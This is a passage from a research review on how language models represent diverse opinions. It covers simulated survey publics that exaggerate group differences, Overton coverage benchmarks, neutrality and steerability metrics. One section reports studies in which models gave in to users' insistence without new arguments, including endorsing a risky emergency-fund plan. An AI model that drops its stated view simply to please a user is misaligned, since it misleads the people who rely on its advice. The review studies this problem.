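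This extra reliance on demographics did not make the models more accurate. None of them predicted individual answers better than a table listing the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points worse.

Chance inflates some of these results. Chen and colleagues calculated the human η² from the full surveys but the models' η² from about 100 respondents per question. Even if 100 answers were unrelated to seven political categories, the categories would explain (7 − 1) / (100 − 1), or about 6%, of the variance on average. The median stereotyping index on the US survey was only 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for much of it. The problem could be far worse for comparisons by country, because the World Values Survey sample was about as small and came from a pool of 63 countries.

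Small samples also widen the apparent gap between the highest and lowest groups. Chen and colleagues report that models typically inflated this gap by a factor of 1.3 to 4.7. But if 20% of every group agrees with a statement and a researcher samples 14 people from each of seven groups, the highest and lowest groups will differ by nearly 30 percentage points on average, though the true gap is zero. Chance can't plausibly explain a jump in η² from 1.5% to 67%, so the largest differences in η² are the best evidence of exaggeration.

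### How both findings can be true

The conflict is partly over the word "flatten", which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson use for lost variety within a group and Chen and colleagues use for lost differences between groups. The caricature model fits both findings because it has no variety within groups and exaggerates the differences between them.

Because η² is a ratio, a high value doesn't show whether the variance within groups has shrunk or the gap between group means has grown. In the face-recognition example, halving the variance within groups alone raises η² from 18% to 31%, while doubling the gap between the means alone raises it to 47%. To tell these changes apart, a researcher has to report the variance within groups and the variance between groups separately, in the same units as the human data.

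In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used data from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each respondent to two models through 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and income, and how important the respondent considered each of 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions that the respondent had answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

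A regression predicted the answers from the attributes. The variance it explains corresponds to the between-group part, except that it covers all 31 attributes at once. The unexplained variance is the disagreement among people with similar profiles. Suchecki and Florès divided both by the variance of people's answers to the same question, so 1 means all the variation among people.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
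|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The profile produced two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's, and much of the remaining variation disappeared. Gemini's total variance was close to the human total, so measuring only total variance would have missed most of the problem.

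The unexplained variance in people's answers includes the effects of carelessness and passing moods as well as lasting differences of opinion. If carelessness and mood accounted for half of the total variance, the lasting unexplained part would be 0.308, not far above Gemini's 0.255. The explained part would still be 0.192, less than a third of Gemini's. The evidence that Gemini exaggerates differences between profiles is therefore stronger than the evidence that it loses variety within them. GPT-5-mini shows both effects even under this assumption.

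Asking the model again did not restore the variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 of the profiles, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as people's unexplained variance.

The study also compares how people and models connect values to policies. The importance a person gave to equal treatment accounted for 14% of the explained variance in people's answers on whether the government should reduce income differences, compared with 48% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-5-mini. People who care equally about equal treatment still disagree about redistribution, perhaps because they weigh equal treatment against different things. The models' answers tracked the stated value much more closely, so a profile that lists someone's values can still lose the trade-offs between them.

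A third study found the same combination between political parties. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three US surveys. The results below are for one survey, which covered issues from climate change to taxes, and are given as multiples of the human values.

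| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Two separate samples of people differed far less than this, with ratios for the gap and for the spread within parties ranging from 0.98 to 1.09. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, had the most extreme results, but it answered all the questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more uniform. The other two models answered each question separately.

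### When every group gives the same answer

Models don't exaggerate group differences on every question. In the European study, Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's answers about political interest varied less than people's, both within and between groups. The profile explained variance equal to 0.100 of the human variance in Gemini's answers and 0.054 in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 0.208 in people's. Gemini answered "quite interested" 80% of the time and GPT-5-mini 89%, compared with 33% of people. One person in five was "not at all interested", an answer the models gave about once in 1,000 times.

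*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) describes a similar collapse. A model chose among several options on behalf of real Turkish survey respondents, one at a time. On average, 69% of the choices in a scenario fell on the most common option. When the same model estimated the whole population's answers at once, that figure was 36%. Both figures come from the model, so comparing them doesn't show which method was closer to people's actual answers.

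The collapse was worst in scenarios with one sensible answer, where the average total variation distance between segments of the simulated population was 0.11, compared with 0.37 in scenarios that involved a trade-off. Group differences may therefore be best preserved on the questions that matter most for value trade-offs, though they may also be exaggerated there.

Other studies found that models lost variety but roughly preserved group differences. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models understated how much people's well-being varies but largely preserved its relation to social and economic position. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, but their answers predicted the direction of group differences on three of the four dimensions tested.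 Grief-Albert and colleagues, however, found that base models can shrink group differences. The loss of variety within groups is therefore the more consistent finding, while the effect on differences between groups depends on the model and the question.

### Equal totals, opposite correlations

Totals also don't show which opinions the same person holds together. Suppose the 100 people answer yes or no to whether the police may use face recognition and whether they may track phones. Fifty say yes to each question. Forty say yes to both, 40 say no to both, and 20 say yes to only one. The correlation between the two answers is 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1.

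A simulated public also gives 50 yes answers to each question, but only 10 people accept both forms of surveillance, 10 reject both, and 80 accept exactly one. The correlation between the two answers is −0.6. The total variation distance between the real and simulated publics is 0 on each question, but 0.60 across the four combinations of answers. Most people in the real public seem to favour either safety or privacy on both questions. Most people in the simulated public accept only some surveillance, which is a different way of trading off the same two values.

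Hou and Wang show that the covariance of two answers, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, splits into two parts, just as variance does: the average covariance within groups and the covariance of the group means. If a model answers each question separately for a given profile, its answers are independent within that profile, so the within-group part is zero.

Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B say yes to each surveillance question. If a model gets these rates right but answers each question separately, its answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.16 instead of 0.6. If it instead gives every member of a group that group's majority answer, the correlation is 1. Answering separately can therefore make opinions look too weakly or too strongly correlated, depending on how much the model exaggerates the difference between the groups.

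### Correlations across the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini answer for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on Reddit posts attributed to each group. The researchers collected 500 answers from each version to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

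To measure links between questions, they first calculated each group's average answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose options have no order. For every pair of questions, they then calculated the correlation between the averages across the ten groups, and compared the resulting table of correlations with the same table for people.

OpinionGPT was closer than persona prompts to people's answer distributions for eight of the ten groups. But persona prompts came closer to the human pattern of correlations, with a score of 0.158 compared with 0.090 for OpinionGPT. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompts scored 0.240 and OpinionGPT scored −0.018.

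This reversal is small compared with the failure of both methods. Randomly shuffled human data scored about 0, and two halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. The result also depends on the measure. The score reflects which pairs of questions have relatively high or low correlations, not whether the correlations are the right size. When size was measured, OpinionGPT had a smaller error than persona prompts for individual questions (0.638 compared with 0.679), but persona prompts did better for topics.

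The study tested only one small model and calculated correlations from ten group averages, not from individuals' answers. It therefore measures only the between-group part of the covariance. Two opinions can be correlated across countries but not among the people of any one country, and this method would not detect the difference. With only ten averages, one unusual group can also change a correlation considerably.

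### Simulated people are too consistent

Bang and colleagues instead measured how strongly individuals' answers to different questions were correlated. Across all three surveys, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated publics as among people. Two samples of people differed by no more than 8% on this measure.

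Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely tend to hold a consistent ideology. The models gave nearly everyone a consistent ideology. The two open models did this even though they answered each question separately, which should have weakened the correlations between answers. This is likely because the models exaggerated party differences, as in the example where every member of a group gives the majority answer.

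Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in the answers to their 15 questions. They estimated how many independent dimensions the answers varied along, a number that would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and 1 if every answer followed from a single trait. The estimate was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Noise in people's answers weakens correlations and so raises the human figure, which may explain part of the difference.

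*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison of nine models, also reports that models often answer too consistently and alter the relationships between traits. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells synthetic research, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate these faults. Adding detail to the profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others.

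### Adding variety without adding noise

Random answers weaken correlations. If a model's answers to the two surveillance questions always agree, replacing about 23% of its answers with coin flips lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.6, the human value. But the model then sometimes contradicts itself when it answers the same question twice, and no simulated person has a lasting reason to accept one form of surveillance and reject the other.

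Bang and colleagues tested three common remedies: higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and invented life stories. All three reduced the excess correlations, but mainly by making answers less stable. When one of the surveys questioned people again after ten days, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. With these remedies, Qwen's rate was 15% to 18%, so a researcher using it to simulate a repeated survey would see opinions change when nothing had happened.

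Training on human answers can make a model's answers more varied without making the relationships between variables match those found in people. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 people played attackers choosing between two targets. Each person estimated how likely it was that new security measures protected the first target, the second or both. People gave 340 different combinations of estimates, while GPT-4.1 gave only 19. After training on about 30 people's answers, the model gave between 244 and 374, depending on how the researchers chose the sample. But no trained version reliably reproduced the original study's estimates of how the experimental conditions affected people's beliefs and choices.

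Bang and colleagues' own remedy is to give each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how important six values are to them, and where they depart from their party. For example, a strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than most Democrats on climate policy. The researchers draw these traits at random, giving more departures to people who follow politics less. They then make each person's answers more stable and adjust the totals to match survey results for each party.

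This reduced Qwen's excess correlation between unrelated issues from 1.73 to 1.10 times the human level on the survey with the ten-day follow-up, and the model's answers were 95% as stable as people's. The researchers' method had the smallest correlation error of the methods compared at equal stability, in all six combinations of open model and survey. The error was still larger than the difference between two human samples.

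Most of the improvement came from the stated departures from the party line. The value priorities helped Qwen slightly and made Gemma slightly worse, so telling a model what a person values did not reliably produce realistic combinations of opinions. The departures were less effective with GPT-6.1 Sol because it applied each one to every question on the topic. For example, a Democrat described as more conservative on climate policy became more conservative on every climate question.

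## Whether a single answer covers the competing views

Comparing many replies with a survey can't show whether any single reply presents the competing views. Overton pluralism therefore needs its own test.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called OvertonBench in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They collected views from the public instead of listing reasonable views themselves, and asked the people who held those views whether a model's answer represented them.

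### How OvertonBench works

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are about political topics such as gun control and the death penalty. The other 45 are about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age. These come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world wrote for language models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues left out questions of fact and political questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

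They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. The procedure for a question was as follows:

1. Participants wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models in random order and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
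3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, using a method adapted from the consultation platform Polis. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and the number of groups varies by question.
5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

The groups reflect real differences of opinion, though they overlap. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

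The coverage of model M's answer to question x is the share of viewpoints it covers:

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

W(x) is the set of viewpoints, and |W(x)| is its size. The sum is the number of viewpoints y that the answer covers. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

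The participants formed six groups on gun control. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one that wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and one with a mixed position (5%). Its coverage was 2/6 = 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six groups.

This test measures something quite different from a survey comparison. Suppose each of the five answers on face recognition is a viewpoint, and people feel represented only by a reply that gives their own answer. All five imagined models then score 0.20, because each of their replies gives one of the five answers. On the weighted version, the midpoint model scores 0.05, the majority model 0.35 and the matching model 0.265 on average. The matching model scores below the majority model even though it scores perfectly on every measure of distance from the public. A reply that set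 out all five positions well would score 1 on both versions.

### What the eight models covered

Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. Counting every viewpoint covered by at least one of the eight models brings the score to 0.687, so even together they missed nearly a third of the viewpoints on an average question.

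Only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance would explain. The ranking also changed with the subject. On the political questions o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, while on the everyday questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. The low scores overall are more informative than the ranking.

A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530, and the other seven models scored lower. They often failed to represent even the most common view, so they weren't simply siding with the majority. Hedged answers in which nobody recognises their own position would produce low scores, but so could a strict threshold for counting a view as covered. If seven of the ten people who hold a view rate an answer 5 and the other three rate it 1, the average is 3.8 and the view doesn't count as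 covered, even though most of its holders feel fully represented.

Very small groups are a more serious problem for the unweighted score. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.50. Its weighted coverage was 0.068, which works out to four people, one for each viewpoint it covered. On conversion therapy for gay people, the same model covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held those two, and the other 11 had one holder each.

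A view that only one participant in 60 holds may not count as reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' definition. Whether a model covers a one-person viewpoint also depends on a single rating, and with eight models, one will often get a 4 by luck. The pooled figure of 0.687 is therefore probably too high. The weighted scores largely avoid these problems and are still far below 1, so the finding that the models left out views many people hold seems sound.

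### Newer models and automated judges

Most of the eight models date from early 2025, and the project page from Poole-Dayan and colleagues still lists only those eight. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They gave it a participant's written view and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other ratings was almost as good, with an error of 0.70.

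Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human scores and those of an automated judge, but they tested the judge only on the 15 political questions. They also replaced the human ratings with the judge's for one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which almost guarantees a high correlation. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first by the judge's scores and seventh by the human ratings. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

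The same judge gave Grok-4 a score of 0.348 on the political questions, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, the lowest of the 11 models. These scores suggest that newer models don't cover more views, but the judge is too unreliable to confirm this.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) ran a later model, GPT-5.4, on all 60 questions and got a score of 0.441. This score isn't comparable with DeepSeek V3's 0.417 because they told GPT-5.4 to discuss several perspectives, used a different judge, and changed the judging criterion. Under the original prompt, the judge assesses how well the whole reply represents a participant, which Fu and colleagues argue favours replies that take one side. Their judge instead checks whether the reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's.

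Human raters face the same ambiguity. A supporter of face recognition might rate a balanced reply 5 because it includes the case for the cameras, or 3 because half of it argues against them. It will be hard to tell whether coverage has improved until people rate the newer models under a clear instruction.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Developers who worry about political bias usually aim for neutrality, which differs from covering the competing views. The 15 political questions come from Model Slant, a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models and judged their partisan slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

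Among the seven models that appear in both studies, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that those covering more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41). They suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes several views may look biased by comparison.

Seven models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could even be positive. Coverage and slant can also rise together for a simpler reason, when an answer satisfies a majority on one side of a dispute rather than covering many views. On gun control, o4-mini gained its coverage by satisfying the 61% of participants who wanted stricter laws, along with a small mixed group. Such an answer will probably look slanted to everyone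 else.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide better evidence, with newer models and 7,434 American participants. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides of an issue approve of equally and as much as possible. They took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts and had GPT-5.4 answer each in several ways. Many of the questions were angry or leading. The balanced version gave each side one short paragraph of equal length and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

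| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Readers on each side rated the balanced answers only 0.06 lower than answers that took their own side. An answer can therefore present both sides without looking partisan. However, the researchers built the balanced answers from two arguments they had already generated, and GPT-5.4 didn't achieve the same balance by default. The study also divides each issue into two sides, whereas OvertonBench found six positions on gun control alone.

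Model Slant also tested instructing models to be neutral as a remedy for slant. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), this made their answers more ambivalent, and users found them more neutral. A more ambivalent answer doesn't necessarily cover more views, because it can express doubt without explaining what either side thinks.

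Stray and colleagues criticise the OvertonScore because it always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though longer answers are harder to read and including one group's view may lower another group's approval. This is true of the formula, but coverage in the human study depends on ratings, and people may rate an answer lower if it also makes their opponents' case. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their side.

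### Naming considerations and weighing them

A reply can mention both privacy and safety without saying how much either should count. *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores identifying considerations separately from weighing them. It pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Some criteria test whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration, such as the interests of someone the decision affects. Others test whether it explains how conflicting considerations bear on each other.

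Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. Negative weights mark things that good reasoning should avoid. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. A language model checks the criteria one by one.

The main test covered the reasoning that 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, produce before they reply. On average, the models satisfied 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for weighing them. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but its listed results for the 14 models average 47.9%.) The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.1, at 52.8% and 43.3%. On average, models missed relevant considerations almost as often as they failed to weigh them, which fits the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' explanations.

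A score near 0.5 isn't necessarily poor. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, it scored 0.53 out of 1. Other experts' reasoning for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55, which suggests the criteria don't favour either side.

Length also affects the results because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. In three of the model families, the smallest model scored highest. Some developers release only a summary of their models' reasoning, which may lower those models' scores. More importantly for users, the scores for reasoning correlated only weakly with the scores for final replies (0.21 across models). The people a policy would harm may appear in a model's reasoning but not in its reply to the user.

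Training a model to cover more viewpoints can encourage it to write lists. Fu and colleagues rewarded small models for matching as many reference viewpoints as possible. In one example, about playing video games at work when there is nothing to do, the trained model lists ten perspectives, from happiness to the duty to contribute to society, without saying when any of them should outweigh another. When the researchers left out a reward for making each perspective distinct, the replies kept getting longer during training, as the model raised its coverage by writing more.

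### Which views belong in the answer

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a coverage score needs a validity check, since a system can look more pluralistic just by listing more views, including some that nobody supports. If a reply on face recognition covers four of the public's five positions and adds six that the model made up, its coverage is 0.80, but people hold only 40% of the views it lists. OvertonBench reports only coverage.

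The best-known danger is *false balance*, the presentation of a settled question as an open debate. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that false balance makes people less aware of a scientific consensus. It also tests whether models resort to false balance when a user is sceptical of established science, and finds that this isn't their main failure. The finding is reassuring about the models tested, but it doesn't show that a future model trained to maximise coverage would avoid false balance.

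OvertonBench can't detect false balance because it leaves out factual questions. A model that presented two sides of everything, including the shape of the Earth, could get a high score. To catch this, a test would need some settled questions, on which a good answer either omits the rejected view or says it is wrong. On topics that mix facts and values, such as face recognition, a good answer would state the facts plainly and give different views only on the values.

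People also disagree about which questions are open. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants complained about false balance more often with the balanced answers than with the default ones, though they strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers.

The tests differ in who decides which views count. In OvertonBench, participants propose the views and their votes define the groups, so the researchers have less influence over the list. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from natural crowd discussions and uses a model to judge which of them a reply expresses. *MOREBENCH* relies on experts, nearly three quarters of them men and more than half from the United States. Fu and colleagues trained their models on viewpoints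 that ChatGPT mostly wrote and people then reviewed, so a view that ChatGPT left out would earn no reward.

Coverage also depends on the population. A reply that represents only the people who favour face recognition to some degree has a weighted coverage of 0.55 in the example town and 0.40 in the neighbouring town, where 40% are in favour. All of OvertonBench's participants live in the United States, including those who answered the PRISM questions. People in another country might hold positions that no American participant proposed, and a model that omitted them would not score lower on the current test. Wu and Bodhwani suggest defining a separate set of views for each population.

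### Whether disagreement survives a user's pressure

A reply that covers every view is of limited use if the model drops all but one of them as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism should also be tested over a conversation. They say a model should acknowledge the limits of any position it presents, point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only when it has a reason to.

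The main example is a user who plans to put an emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model first explains why such a fund should be stable and easy to withdraw. The user calls this too cautious and asks for confirmation, but gives no new argument. The model then says going ahead makes sense. A coverage test that pooled the two replies would find both views, although the user ends the conversation with only their own view.

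To measure this, Vishwarupe and colleagues define a Pluralistic Repair Score, which is the average over all replies to pressure of

S × G × R

S is 1 if the reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses, and G is 1 if it names a competing view or contrary evidence. Each is otherwise 0. R is 1 if the model keeps its position and justifies it, or changes it because of a new argument or consideration. R is 0.5 if the reasons for a change are mixed, and 0 if the model just gives in. The score is the product of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any one of them scores 0 overall.

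The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 researcher-written conversations and GPT-4o on 100 of them. In each conversation, the user makes a claim that involves values and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the replies. Under pressure, Claude moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time and GPT-4o 81.4%. When the models changed their position, the annotators found a good reason in 18.4% of Claude's cases and 11.2% of GPT-4o's. Claude acknowledged the limits of its view in 24.7% of its first replies but only 11.6% of its second replies.

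Both models resisted most on claims that could be checked against evidence and gave way most on personal and professional matters. If this pattern is general, disagreement disappears most easily on questions that facts can't settle, which are the ones pluralism is meant for.

The size of the effect is less certain. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user wasn't always a fault. The annotators also had to code ambiguous cases as giving in, which probably makes the models look worse than they were, although Vishwarupe and colleagues say the bias runs the other way. The mean scores of 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o are harder to interpret. Under the formula, the mean can't exceed the share of replies with S = 1, which was 11.6% for Claude's second replies, so a mean of 0.21 is possible only if it leaves out many conversations.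 The separate rates are therefore more reliable evidence than the combined score. Both models are also well behind current ones.

The score depends on what annotators accept as a good reason. One annotator might count only published evidence, while another might also count a user's experience of being stopped by the police after a false match. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting the score under several such standards, because how much the scores differ is also informative.

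They also propose adding a standard message that pressures the model to existing tests of pluralism. In OvertonBench, participants could then rate the model's replies before and after that message, and researchers could see which viewpoints the second reply dropped.

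## Whether a model can be steered to different trade-offs

Users can change a model's answer by insisting, but they can also openly ask for a different trade-off. Someone who cares more about privacy than most people do can say so and request advice on that basis. If the model has kept the different ways of weighing privacy against safety, it should use the one the user wants. If it has only one trade-off, its answers will stay much the same whatever the user asks for.

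### Scoring a model on several trade-offs

Sorensen and colleagues turn this idea into a benchmark formula. It needs a set of objectives, here how well a reply protects privacy and how well it protects safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A *trade-off function* f combines the scores into one number, for instance as a weighted sum:

f = w × privacy + (1 − w) × safety

The researcher asks model M to follow each function in turn. If M_f is the model steered towards f, the total score over all the functions in the test is

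Σ f(M_f)

With just two functions, privacy alone (w = 1) and safety alone (w = 0), a rigid model whose replies always score 0.6 on both values gets a total of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A steerable model scores 0.9 on privacy and 0.2 on safety when told to favour privacy, and the reverse when told to favour safety, so its total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

A high total doesn't prove that a model is steerable, because the formula also rewards general quality. A rigid model that scored 0.95 on both values would total 1.9. A model that never changes also meets Sorensen and colleagues' formal definition of steerable, which requires only that no other request would raise the model's score on f. A researcher can distinguish rigid models from steerable ones by also scoring them on functions that don't match the request. When the user asks for safety, the steerable model's privacy score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while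 a rigid model's doesn't change.

The formula can also score a balanced reply below a one-sided one. For a user who puts 60% of the weight on privacy, the all-privacy reply scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a balanced reply with 0.6 on both values scores 0.60. A model that maximises the score would therefore give a one-sided reply to a user who only slightly favours privacy.

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a set of clinical decisions designed to meet their definition, but leaves the steering experiments to future work. Most studies use simpler tests, in which researchers ask a model to take on a value or a group's view and check whether its answers change accordingly.

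### Direction, amount and side effects

Steering can fail in several ways. The answer may not move in the requested direction. It may move in that direction but stop short of the position that people with the requested view hold, or go past it. The model may also change its position on matters the user never mentioned.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, give formulas for errors of amount and for side effects. They treat each text as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, and compare the requested change with the actual one:

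miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change

orthogonality = change at right angles to the request / size of the actual change

Suppose a model's answers on face recognition average 0.20 by default, like those of the 100 people, and a user asks it to answer as a member of group A, whose mean is 0.92. The requested change is 0.72. The caricature model answers 2.00, which is 1.08 too high, so its miscalibration is 1.08 / 0.72 = 1.5. By this measure, it does worse than a model whose answers did not change, which would have a miscalibration of 1.

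As an example of a side effect, suppose a user asks for more weight on safety when discussing face recognition. The model's support for the cameras rises by 0.8, as requested, but its support for stricter gun laws also rises by 0.6. The size of the whole change is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, so the orthogonality is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6.

### Do the answers move as requested?

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests of steering by prompt in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. The six small models they tested are now well out of date, but their method shows why a model's default matters. For 32 traits and views, they told each model to abide by one or more principles, such as doing a thorough job at work, and then asked whether it would say various related statements. Some statements fitted the trait or view and others contradicted it, so a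 model couldn't do well just by saying yes.

They summarised the results in a *steerability index*:

index = (distance from default to extreme − distance from steered answers to extreme) / distance between the two extremes

The "extreme" is a model that always answers in the requested direction, and the distances are Wasserstein distances. Suppose a model sides with privacy 70% of the time by default, 85% when steered towards privacy and 30% when steered away from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index is 0.15 towards privacy and 0.40 away from it. Steering towards privacy covered half of the 0.30 available in that direction, although the lower index makes the model look much harder to steer that way.

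Real models showed a similar asymmetry. With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Miehling and colleagues attribute such differences to both the model's default behaviour and its resistance to steering. The default could explain much of the difference here, because a model can move down by 0.56 only if it starts at 0.56 or higher, which leaves it at most 0.44 to move up.

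More recent models follow explicit requests, at least in what they write. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models the same conflicts with a neutral prompt, a prompt arguing for a target value and a prompt arguing for the competing value. The target value consistently became more prominent when the prompt argued for it and less prominent when the prompt argued for the other side. The paper also tested explicit instructions on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, and the target value came first in all 20 combinations of model and value. The values included power and hedonism, which the models initially disfavoured.

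*RobotValues* (2026) reports much weaker steering when models choose actions for a household robot. When the requested value conflicted with a model's default preference, the model chose the action that served the requested value only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time. Models did better when they correctly recognised which value each action served, so some failures were probably misreadings of the situation. *RobotValues* also scores the action chosen, whereas *Probing the Structure* scores how closely a reply resembles the target value, and a reply can be mostly about privacy without recommending the option that protects it.

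### Unusual views and typical ones

People often hold a view that is unusual for their group, and steering a model to represent them is a harder test. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested this on seven models that newer ones have since replaced. They used Pew survey data to create personas whose stance was either common in their group or uncommon, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. Each model wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported.

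The models took the requested stance 9.7 percentage points less often when it was unusual for the group. The gap was largest in politics, where they took typical stances 92.5% of the time and unusual ones 75.9% of the time. Even though the prompt stated the stance outright, the models sometimes wrote what a typical member of the group would say. Many people hold views that are unusual for their group. By the researchers' count, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

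GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model and the least varied. It took the requested political stance nearly every time when that stance was common in the group, but its statements differed little in meaning. It scored 0.186 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.535 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on example replies. Among the models built on Llama 2, those trained on human feedback took the requested stance 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for those trained only on example replies, though their training data also differed. Post-training can therefore raise a model's steering score while reducing the variety of what it writes.

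Survey answers barely predicted these results. The stance a model had favoured in the multiple-choice version was the easier one to steer it towards in only 51.5% of cases. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can argue for stronger privacy protection has to test that directly.

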